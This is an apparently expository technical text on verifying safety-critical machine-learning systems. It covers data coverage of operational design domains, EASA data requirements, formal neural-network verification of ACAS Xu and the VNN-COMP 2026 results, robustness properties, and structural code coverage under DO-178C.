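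The delivery drone may land on grass or tarmac, in visibility of 50 to 2,000 m, at up to 20 m/s. If the engineer splits visibility at 100 m and 200 m and speed at 5 m/s and 10 m/s, the three visibility bins, three speed bins and two surfaces give 18 combinations. The drone's speed in m/s may not exceed a tenth of the visibility in metres, which rules out every landing at 10 m/s or more in visibility below 100 m. That removes two combinations, one for each surface, and leaves 16. If the flight logs contain landings in 12 of them, coverage is 75%.

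Some bins contain both permitted and forbidden landings. In the bin for visibility between 50 m and 100 m, the drone may land at 6 m/s if it can see 80 m but not if it can see only 55 m. The engineer has to keep this bin, because removing it would also remove permitted landings. But a single record at 80 m is then enough to count the bin as covered, even though the data may include no landings close to the limit.

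Stefani and colleagues define coverage in this way:

coverage = (required combinations that contain data) ÷ (required combinations)

Stefani and colleagues accept only a coverage value of 1. Any other value depends heavily on the bins. If each parameter had a single bin, one record would give full coverage. Halving the width of every bin for three numerical parameters multiplies the number of combinations by eight. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins for parameters that matter more for safety. They also suggest first merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, as long as this hides no difference that affects safety.

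### Covering pairs instead of every combination

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten parameters with five bins each have 9,765,625 combinations, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Testers of conventional software face the same problem and often settle for *pairwise* coverage, in which every pair of values from two different parameters appears in at least one test. Twenty parameters with five bins each have only 4,750 such pairs, and each test covers 190 of them. A stricter version requires tests to cover all 142,500 triples.

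Three yes-or-no conditions show what this leaves out. Rain, darkness and the presence of a pedestrian have eight combinations and twelve pairs of values, and these four cases cover all twelve pairs:

| Rain | Dark | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

The four tests include a pedestrian in the dark, a pedestrian in the rain and rain in the dark, but no pedestrian on a dark, rainy road. A detector that failed only in that combination would pass all four. Pairwise coverage is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the number of tests when at most two conditions interact to cause a failure, but engineers rarely know in advance whether that is true.

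Choosing data this way also changes the measured accuracy. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tested an object detector on labelled photographs from the COCO dataset. They picked images that covered all pairs, triples or groups of four properties in a small ontology, then compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. As they moved from pairs to groups of four, the test images became less like the original data. They conclude that combinatorial selection will never reproduce the quality figures a developer reports.

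### Complete data and representative data

The detector's developers had measured an average over images in their natural proportions, and the combinatorial test sets had different proportions. Data are *complete* if they leave no required part of the domain empty, and *representative* if they occur in proportions that match operation. A dataset can have either property without the other. Suppose a pedestrian detector works in four conditions, and an engineer has a choice of two test sets with 200 images each:

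| Condition | Share of operation | Images in set A | Images in set B | Detector's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 50 | 141 | 1% |
| Wet day | 20% | 50 | 41 | 2% |
| Dry night | 9% | 50 | 18 | 3% |
| Wet night | 1% | 50 | 0 | 20% |

Set A is complete but far from representative. Set B matches the proportions closely enough to pass a standard chi-squared test, but it has no images of wet nights. This could easily happen by chance, since 13% of random samples of 200 images would contain none.

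In operation, the detector fails on 1.57% of images. Testing on Set B would give a close estimate, about 1.4% on average, but would not show that the detector misses one pedestrian in five on wet nights. Testing on Set A would show that weakness, but would give an overall failure rate of 6.5%, about four times the actual rate.

An engineer who knows the shares can correct the figure from set A by multiplying the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of operation and adding up the results:

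0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 2% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.57%

Wiesbrock and Großmann give the same formula later in their paper, so their "never" is too strong. A combinatorial test set can reproduce the developer's average if someone supplies the shares.

### Adding probabilities to an ontology

Wiesbrock and Grossmann (2024) point out in *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies* that an ordinary ontology may be enough to check whether training data are complete, but it has no information about how often each case occurs. They propose adding a probability to every combination of properties that the ontology allows.

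There are too many combinations, several million, to estimate a probability for each, so the engineer first estimates the distribution of each property separately. Published statistics may give the distribution of people's ages, and a bell curve describes their heights well. The engineer then adds the dependencies between properties, because without them the model produces unrealistic cases. Suppose 20% of pedestrians are children and 15% are under 1.4 m tall, all of them children. If a program drew age and height independently, 12% of its test cases would be adults under 1.4 m.

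Once the probabilities are set, a program can draw random test cases in realistic proportions. In a German research project on trains, Wiesbrock and Großmann's software turns each drawn case into a three-dimensional scene and shows it to an object detector. The correct answer is known because the software placed the objects.

The researchers tried the idea on a network trained to recognise attributes of pedestrians in the PETA dataset, for which the developer's accuracy was about 0.955. A test set spread evenly over the combinations gave a significantly different figure. Test sets that matched the frequency of each label came closer to the developer's figure, whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from the researchers' own estimates. Adding estimated dependencies between labels brought the result closer still.

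This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers drew every test set from the training data and judged success by agreement with the developer's figure. If PETA's mix of pedestrians differs from the mix on a particular street, a method that reproduces the developer's figure gives the wrong answer for that street. The researchers estimated the probabilities from web statistics and their own experience, so the probabilities need validating like any other part of the specification.

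Sometimes the right proportions are a matter of policy. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest that if skin colour should make no difference to a system, the test set should represent all skin colours equally, whatever their shares in the population.

### What EASA asks for

European aviation guidance treats completeness and representativeness as separate requirements. EASA sets them out in a Concept Paper, whose Issue 02 dates from March 2024. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) summarises the relevant parts of EASA's guidance:

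- **DA-04.** The developer must write down quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and a traceable origin.
- **DM-07-2.** Data are representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. EASA expects developers to check this with statistical goodness-of-fit tests.
- **DM-08.** The test data must cover the whole ODD.
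- **LM-16.** Coverage of the ODD's parameters should be pairwise.

Under DM-08, coverage must have "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and EASA leaves developers to justify what level is necessary. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. Stefani and colleagues chose to require coverage of every combination of bins, which is much stricter than pairwise coverage.

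The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA had also published draft specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

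EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find out how developers could meet its data requirements in practice. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. The team tried existing methods first on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu).

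None of the methods could isolate even a few of those factors. Most had been designed for other purposes, so experts had to interpret their "fuzzy" results carefully. The methods gave some useful results for tabular data and images but none for speech, and no single tool was enough for any problem. The team recommends using the ODD to decide what data to collect, then using the trained model's errors to find what is still missing. EASA does not formally endorse the contractors' conclusions, but their study is the broadest practical test of the question so far.

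### Coverage of a collision-avoidance system

Bin counting is at its most practical when a domain has only a few numerical parameters. Stefani and colleagues applied it to VerticalCAS, the simplified system for climbs and descents that appears above as VCAS. They pooled 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier projects and divided the system's five variables into bins:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
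|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

They then removed combinations that they judged unable to lead to a collision. One rule limits the altitude difference. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 ft of each other vertically. The intruder flies level in these scenarios, so only the aircraft's own climb or descent can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 ft per second. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that could still end in a near collision is

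h_max = 100 + 53.3 × τ

up to the domain's limit of 1,500 ft. With 10 seconds left, this is 100 + 533 = 633 ft. Two aircraft 700 ft apart would still be at least 167 ft apart at the closest approach, so the researchers excluded that state. From about 26 seconds onwards, the bound reaches 1,500 ft and excludes nothing.

Another rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, because the own aircraft is either below the intruder and descending or above it and climbing. Since the bins are symmetrical around zero, this rule removes half of the 192,000 combinations. The altitude bound removes another 19,584, which leaves 76,416.

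The recorded states filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. After the researchers applied both rules, the states filled 2,001 of the remaining 76,416, or 2.62%. Coverage fell because the rules removed 60% of all combinations but 69% of the occupied ones. The low figures are unsurprising because nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, and each occupied combination holds more than 300 records on average. The list of 74,415 empty combinations is more useful, since the researchers can turn them into new test scenarios.

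The strict criterion also makes the data look worse than a pairwise criterion might. With 100, 60 and 32 bins, 6,000 well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values. The 6,455 occupied combinations could therefore have covered every pair, but they did not, since the researchers' plot of altitude against time shows large empty areas.

### What the reduction leaves out

Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but most of the reduction comes from using only one bin each for the previous advisory and the intruder's vertical speed, not from limits on what the aircraft can physically reach. This cuts the number of combinations by 99.7%, from 55,296,000 to 192,000.

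Stefani and colleagues give the intruder's vertical speed one bin because it does not vary in their scenarios, but the written domain allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min. Even with 100% coverage of the reduced space, we would learn nothing about intruders that manoeuvre. If both aircraft can manoeuvre, the gap can close twice as fast, and the bound at 10 seconds rises from 633 ft to 1,167 ft. They acknowledge that the closing speeds must be added in that case.

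The rule about aircraft moving apart fails too. Suppose a drone is 300 ft below an intruder and descending at 500 ft/min, while the intruder descends at 2,500 ft/min. The rule excludes this state because the drone is below the intruder and descending, but the gap closes in nine seconds.

It also excludes some dangerous encounters with level intruders. An aircraft that is 20 ft below the intruder and descending at 100 ft/min will be only 37 ft below it 10 seconds later, at the closest approach. That is a near mid-air collision, even though the two aircraft are moving apart vertically. A faulty system might also tell a safely descending aircraft to climb back towards the intruder, and testers who skipped these states would miss that fault.

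The previous advisory gets one bin because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter, but it affects what the system should advise next. The VCAS version with Safety Nets has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. A combination in the reduced space counts as covered once a record has exercised any one of them.

These exclusions don't make the method unsound. An engineer could restore the two variables and keep diverging states, but would then have many more combinations to fill. But the count of 76,416 describes a narrower domain than the written one, so a coverage figure should come with a list of everything the engineer excluded and why.

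### Tracing data to the domain and back

A coverage count is out of date as soon as someone changes the domain or the data. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes a permanent link between the two. It describes an ODD as a set of scenarios, each of which combines the movements of the system's own vehicle and of other vehicles with an environment, such as a city street with at least 500 lux of light. A *support function* then assigns each scenario the data points that are examples of it.

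The engineer can use this link to check whether every scenario has some data, whether it has enough, and whether the data are spread without bias. The engineer can also use it to find images that belong to no scenario. Either such an image lies outside the domain, or somebody left a condition out of the domain. If the developers later decide that the car will not drive at night, they can find the images they collected only for night driving.

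Rabe's workflow starts with a description of the domain in ordinary language. The engineer identifies its dimensions, writes formal scenarios, compares an existing dataset with them, then removes unnecessary data and collects what is missing. He expects smaller datasets to preserve performance, but this is a doctoral proposal, and he has not yet run the planned tests on three public driving datasets. Removing images from outside the domain could also do harm, for instance if the network had learned from them what is not a pedestrian.

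Matching data to an operational design domain (ODD) requires labels for every dimension of the domain, and most image collections don't record rainfall or road conditions. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* presents a partly automated method that uses AI models that handle both text and images to look for the ODD's attributes in driving datasets. This saves a lot of labelling work but makes the coverage figure depend on another trained system. One record is enough for a combination of conditions to count as covered, so if the model mislabels a single daytime image as a wet night, the coverage figure can hide the fact that the data contain no real wet-night images.

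### What an occupied bin shows

An occupied bin shows that the data contain at least one case from that part of the domain. If the data are a log of tests, it also shows that the system ran there. Stefani and colleagues make clear that it doesn't show the system behaved correctly. Their coverage ratio uses only the inputs, so it would be the same if every advisory had been wrong.

They compare this with an established account of how tests find faults in ordinary software. A test must run the faulty part of the program, the fault must corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption must reach the output. Filling a bin is comparable only to the first step.

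Even a correct answer is weak evidence about the rest of the bin. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, one success lets an engineer conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 independent tests without a failure. Doing this for each of the 76,416 combinations in the VerticalCAS study would take almost 23 million tests.

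Those tests would have to be random samples from each bin, unless failures are equally likely everywhere within it. Wiesbrock and Großmann call this assumption the *uniformity hypothesis* and advise splitting bins until it is plausible. For VerticalCAS, a bin is 30 ft high, 200 ft/min wide and one second long, and the correct advisory may change within it. Halving every bin along all three variables would raise the number of tests to more than 180 million.

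## Formal properties and proof

A proof can cover every state in a bin at once, including all the states between the test points. It needs a precise rule to prove, and for neural networks this is usually a *formal property* of the kind that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe. For every input *x* that satisfies a condition *P*, the output *f*(*x*) must satisfy a condition *Q*:

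∀x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

In collision avoidance, *P* might be that the intruder is far behind and no faster, and *Q* that the network advises "clear of conflict". A program called a *verifier* searches for a counterexample, an input for which *P* is true and *Q* is false. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that satisfies *P*, even though there are infinitely many.

A tester looks for the same counterexamples, but only at chosen points. Suppose a network returns the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1, and a rule requires the output to be at most 0.9999. The network breaks this rule when either input is 1. But only about one random pair of inputs in 5,000 breaks it, so 1,000 random tests have an 82% chance of finding no violation.

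### A proof for a network with two neurons

Many networks consist of neurons that apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take this small network, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5. The quickest method is to calculate *interval bounds*, the lowest and highest values each part could have. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second also lies between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether *y* can exceed 1.5, because the calculation allows x₂ to be 0 in the first ReLU and 1 in the second at the same time.

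*Linear bounds* keep track of the inputs. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. The second ReLU simply equals x₂, because x₂ is never negative. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

This proves the property, but linear bounds still overestimate *y*. To find its true maximum, the verifier *splits* the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU passes its input on, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.
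- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂, which is also at most 1.

So *y* never exceeds 1, and the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The verifier has to add the formulas before computing the limits, because interval bounds would still give an upper limit of 2 in the first case.

A verifier can also split the square of possible inputs into smaller squares and apply interval bounds to each. It can prove that *y* is at most 1.5 with four equal squares and at most 1.01 with 10,000, but it can never prove a bound of 1 this way.

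A verifier is *sound* if its answers are always right, and *complete* if it can always reach an answer, given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. For example, they don't settle whether *y* can exceed 1.5. Splitting on ReLUs makes a verifier complete, because with the set of ReLUs that pass their input on fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum.

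Complete verification takes a lot of computation, since every ReLU that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases. A network with 300 undecided ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth on the hardest networks.

### The first collision-avoidance proofs

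Reluplex was a verifier that split on a ReLU only when it had to. Katz and colleagues tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLUs. They reported that after it split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the rest could often be resolved from the bounds.

"Reluplex" (Katz et al., 2017) specifies ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The Reluplex solver proved this property for all 42 networks on which it was checked, in just under eight hours total. The proofs took about 1,240 case splits per network, compared with roughly 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs in each network.

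Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. They decided afterwards that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and may keep a turn going when the intruder is already distant. The proof search had worked, but the property it tested did not capture what people wanted.

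A third result did expose a fault in a network. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was a weak left turn, the network should advise either the same turn or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the look-up table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

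None of the ten properties requires that the aircraft avoid a collision. They constrain one advisory at a time, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues hoped to combine their proofs with a separate analysis of where the table's advice keeps aircraft apart. Boniol and colleagues later found that some of the rules conflict with the tables, which is another reason to treat these proofs as evidence about particular rules.

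### What verifiers can prove now

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

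The table gives the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 100% |
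| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

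Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. In 2017, the proofs that Reluplex completed for one property took more than two and a half hours per network on average, and it ran out of time on four networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that year that uses linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold, which shows how much splitting contributes.

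Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner solved every VGGNet-16 problem. Some of those problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. For one problem set, Li and Nguyen of George Mason University rewrote networks so that bounds alone would determine the state of fewer ReLUs, without changing the networks' outputs. The set had 120 problems, including some on the original networks. The winner still solved all of them, while SuperSimple solved 43%. Whether a property holds is extensional, but the effort of proving it depends on how the network is written.

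The shares of problems solved do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network, because people chose many of the problems for their difficulty. For the photographs with 100 and 200 classes, they had removed cases that simple linear bounds could prove. Kaulen got a more representative figure by testing six image classifiers that he had trained to be easy to verify. He tested 10,000 properties for each, and α,β-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds in 5% of cases.

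### Errors in the verifier and the arithmetic

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and the competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They accept such a claim unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false claim can earn full marks.

This makes one of the transformer results difficult to interpret. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may have found a better method, but it also received ten penalties on other problem sets, and the transformer problems are a poor test of soundness because the set excludes every case in which a standard search found a counterexample.

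Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong result or a missing counterexample. They included the winner, which was penalised once on a problem set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although it was written in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step. The verifier Marabou can already do this for some kinds of network, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require such proofs from every competitor.

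A sound proof may not cover the program that runs in an aircraft or car, because most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so a rule that the sum must not exceed 0.3 is true in exact arithmetic but false when the computer calculates it. The order of additions can also change the result, and a graphics processor may vary that order from one run to the next. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found inputs that broke supposedly proven properties in this way, and others who built networks with hidden faults that appear only because of rounding.

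Rounding affects the verifiers too. Reluplex is sound in exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues ran a version that used rounded numbers for speed, so its soundness was not guaranteed. A rounding error is unlikely to matter when a property holds by a comfortable margin. An engineer can therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than the requirement, if the maximum rounding error is known.

### Robustness around listed points

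Because of the grounding problem, nobody can write a condition for "a realistic street scene" like those in the ACAS Xu rules. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so engineers use small regions around the training examples instead.

The most common property of this kind is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at a data point *x*, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every *x′* that satisfies

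|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every input i

This is a mixed specification. The rule that small changes must not alter the label would make sense for any image, but it applies only to boxes drawn around listed examples. Like the balls used earlier to describe a domain, these boxes miss anything absent from the data, and proving the rule for every box will not reveal what is missing.

Any mistakes in the labels also carry over into the rule. If someone has labelled a picture of a cyclist as a pedestrian, a network could be provably robust in classifying the cyclist as a pedestrian.

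Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points with five values of δ, the maximum change to each input. At three of the points, the advisory did not change for any δ up to 0.1. At another, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. Larger values of δ took far longer to check. At one point, the proof took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

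A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, each usually with 256 possible levels. If every value may move up or down by up to two levels, the box contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ distinct images. The proof covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do. But nearly all of these images would look the same to a person, and the box would probably not include the original photograph shifted by one pixel, since a shift can change the values near an edge by far more than two levels.

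One of Kaulen's classifiers sorts small photographs into ten classes and classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to two levels would alter the answer, and for another 6.6% it ran out of time. A similar network, trained to resist larger changes of eight levels, was less accurate, with 57.2% of the unaltered images classified correctly and 35.5% proven to withstand changes of that size.

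Networks without such training can do much worse. The traffic-sign problems use nine images and allow each pixel to change by 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. Two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them. High accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even close to the test images.

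### The embedding gap

People state requirements about incomes, sentences or road conditions, but a verifier works on the numbers that enter the network. An engineer has to restate the requirement in terms of those numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the *embedding gap*.

In their example, the network receives an answer of "no" or "yes" as 0 or 1. The engineer could restrict the verifier to those two values, but each additional either-or choice adds computation to the search. The usual shortcut is to allow any value from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that don't correspond to any answer.

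A network with one such input shows what can go wrong:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

The output is 0 for both "no" and "yes", so the network satisfies the rule that *y* must be at most 0.1. If the verifier checks the whole range, it will report a counterexample at *x* = 0.5, where *y* is 0.5. This input does violate the rule, but it represents neither "no" nor "yes". A proof that the rule holds over the whole range would still have been valid for both answers, because the range includes them.

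The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a lender's software divides incomes by 100,000 before passing them to a network, and an engineer who wants to check all incomes up to £200,000 mistakenly sets the limit at 1 instead of 2. The proof will cover only incomes up to £100,000. The verifier would not detect the mistake, because its input does not include the code that does the division.

The gap is much wider for text. The competition's sentence-classification problems come from two safety-related tasks, recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human and handling medical questions. The researchers altered each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, from changing single characters to rephrasing all of it. They used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing all the versions of a given sentence. The property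 requires the classifier to give every point in the box the right label.

The winner proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662, or 61%. The competition accepted any point in the box as a counterexample, even if no sentence corresponds to it, so the results do not show that someone could fool the classifier by rephrasing 61% of the sentences, nor do they measure the size of the embedding gap. The 418 proofs cover all the rephrasings that the researchers generated, but a new one might fall outside the box.

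Adding the missing constraint sometimes closes the gap. Another problem set turns logical formulas, whose variables can only be true or false, into networks. Each network has an extra output that becomes positive whenever an input is not 0 or 1, and the specification rejects any counterexample that makes this output positive. The constraint adds neurons for every variable, but the winner still solved all 100 problems. Nobody knows how to build a similar check for whether an input is the code of a real sentence.

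Cordeiro and colleagues want engineers to write the requirement in its original terms, together with the conversion into numbers, and software to generate the verifier's version. Their language Vehicle does some of this. This approach would also make properties easier to review. The robustness rule takes one line of mathematics, but for an image with 792 input values, its translation into the competition's older specification language is a couple of thousand lines long, and few reviewers would spot a wrong limit in it.

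### Rules that compare two runs

Some requirements concern how a network's outputs for two inputs compare. A lender might require that if the network refuses an applicant, it also refuses anyone with a lower income who is otherwise identical. No single decision can break this rule. Approving an applicant who earns £25,000 and refusing one who earns £30,000 might each be reasonable, but together they break the rule if the applicants are otherwise identical. A labelled dataset may contain no two applicants who differ only in income.

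To check a rule of this kind, the verifier can make two copies of the network with separate inputs and look for a pair that breaks it. Suppose the earlier two-neuron network produces a credit score *y*, with x₂ as the income. The lender refuses anyone whose score is below some cut-off, so the rule holds if lowering the income can never raise the score. Call the higher income x₂ and the lower one x₂′, and keep x₁ the same. Splitting on the first ReLU in each copy gives four cases:

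| | Score with the higher income | Score with the lower income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither income exceeds x₁ | x₁ | x₁ | The scores are equal |
| Only the higher income exceeds x₁ | x₂ | x₁ | The score falls |
| Both incomes exceed x₁ | x₂ | x₂′ | The score falls or stays the same |
| Only the lower income exceeds x₁ | – | – | Impossible |

The rule therefore holds for every pair of applicants and every cut-off, even though x₂ has a minus sign in one part of the formula.

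Real networks are harder because a second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues tried to prove *global robustness*, which means that the network's scores for any two close inputs are also close, but they succeeded only on small networks. The property has to refer to scores because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close yet get different labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more recent version that allows the label to change near the boundary, where the network's confidence is low.

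Modern verifiers can handle useful cases. In the database problems, for example, a network that estimates the number of query results must give a larger estimate for a larger query. The winning verifier proved every property in that set. An aerospace company supplied networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. One type of rule requires the prediction to move in the expected direction when a measurement shifts by 5% to 20%. These rules, along with robustness rules and fixed limits on the output, made up 62 problems, of which the winner proved 45 and refuted 17.

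Until 2026, many such rules could not be stated in the competition's shared format because its specification language could not refer to the same network twice. The version released that year can. Four tools found counterexamples in all 50 new problems about whether the outputs of ACAS Xu networks consistently rise or fall. Proposed rules of this kind need the same validation as the original ten, since it may be correct for an advisory system's scores to change in both directions.

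### Whether the provable properties matter

The main objection to these proofs is that engineers prove the properties they can write down, and for systems that use cameras, those are seldom the properties they care about. They want a detector to find every pedestrian, but if they had a condition *P* that was true of exactly the images containing a pedestrian, they could use it instead of the network. They can prove, however, that a correct answer stays the same when the image changes too little for a person to see.

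One set of problems for indoor robots tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the camera shake on any working robot.

One reply is that a partial specification can still expose a dangerous network, as the limit on leftward speed did in the motorway study. This reply is strongest when the inputs are physical quantities. It is weaker for camera networks, because most partial rules for pedestrians face the grounding problem.

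Another approach is to prove a property of the whole system. In one problem set, a control program comes with a *safety certificate*, a network that marks some states of the system as safe. The verifier checks that every marked state is within the safety limits, and that each step the controller takes from a marked state leads to a marked state. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state will stay within the limits indefinitely. These problems have between two and six state variables. The winning verifier proved six of the 12 certificates correct and refuted the other six.

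Such a proof depends on the equations used to model the system's motion. In a related problem set, researchers replaced the equations for a small drone with a network trained to approximate them, because the network was easier to verify. The winner solved all 80 problems, but its proofs assume that the drone moves as the network predicts.

Researchers have extended the system-level approach to camera-based control, using an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. They joined its controller to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so *P* can describe where the aircraft is. The winner proved 59 of 60 properties, each of which requires the steering to stay close to a simple formula that engineers can use to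 analyse the aircraft's path.

This is the best answer to the objection so far, because the conditions refer to the runway and the aircraft instead of pixel noise. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to wet taxiways if the generator never draws one. Generators may also draw the wrong scene. In a separate problem set, a generator had to draw a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimated the distance from the picture. The winner found that the estimate could fall outside the permitted range in 12 of 21 cases. Either network could be at fault, and engineers would have to compare the generated images with real ones to find out which.

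## Structural coverage in program code and neural networks

Engineers can prove that a system has every property they specified and still miss unintended functions. In conventional aviation software, they look for these functions partly by measuring *structural coverage*, the share of a program's parts that the tests exercise.

### What unexecuted code reveals

DO-178C is the main guidance for software in civil aircraft. Engineers who follow it write tests from the requirements, not from the code. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that the tests should show that the system meets its requirements, has no unintended behaviour and tolerates the faults its designers planned for.

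Imagine an alarm that should sound if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up, or if the pilot presses a test button. The engineers write tests for each part of this requirement, and the software passes them all. A coverage tool then reports that a few lines of code never ran. They silence the alarm when the software is in a maintenance mode. There are three likely explanations:

- **A missing requirement.** Mechanics need the maintenance mode, but nobody wrote it down.
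- **A missing test.** The requirement exists, and the testers overlooked it.
- **An unintended function.** A programmer used the mode during development and forgot to remove it.

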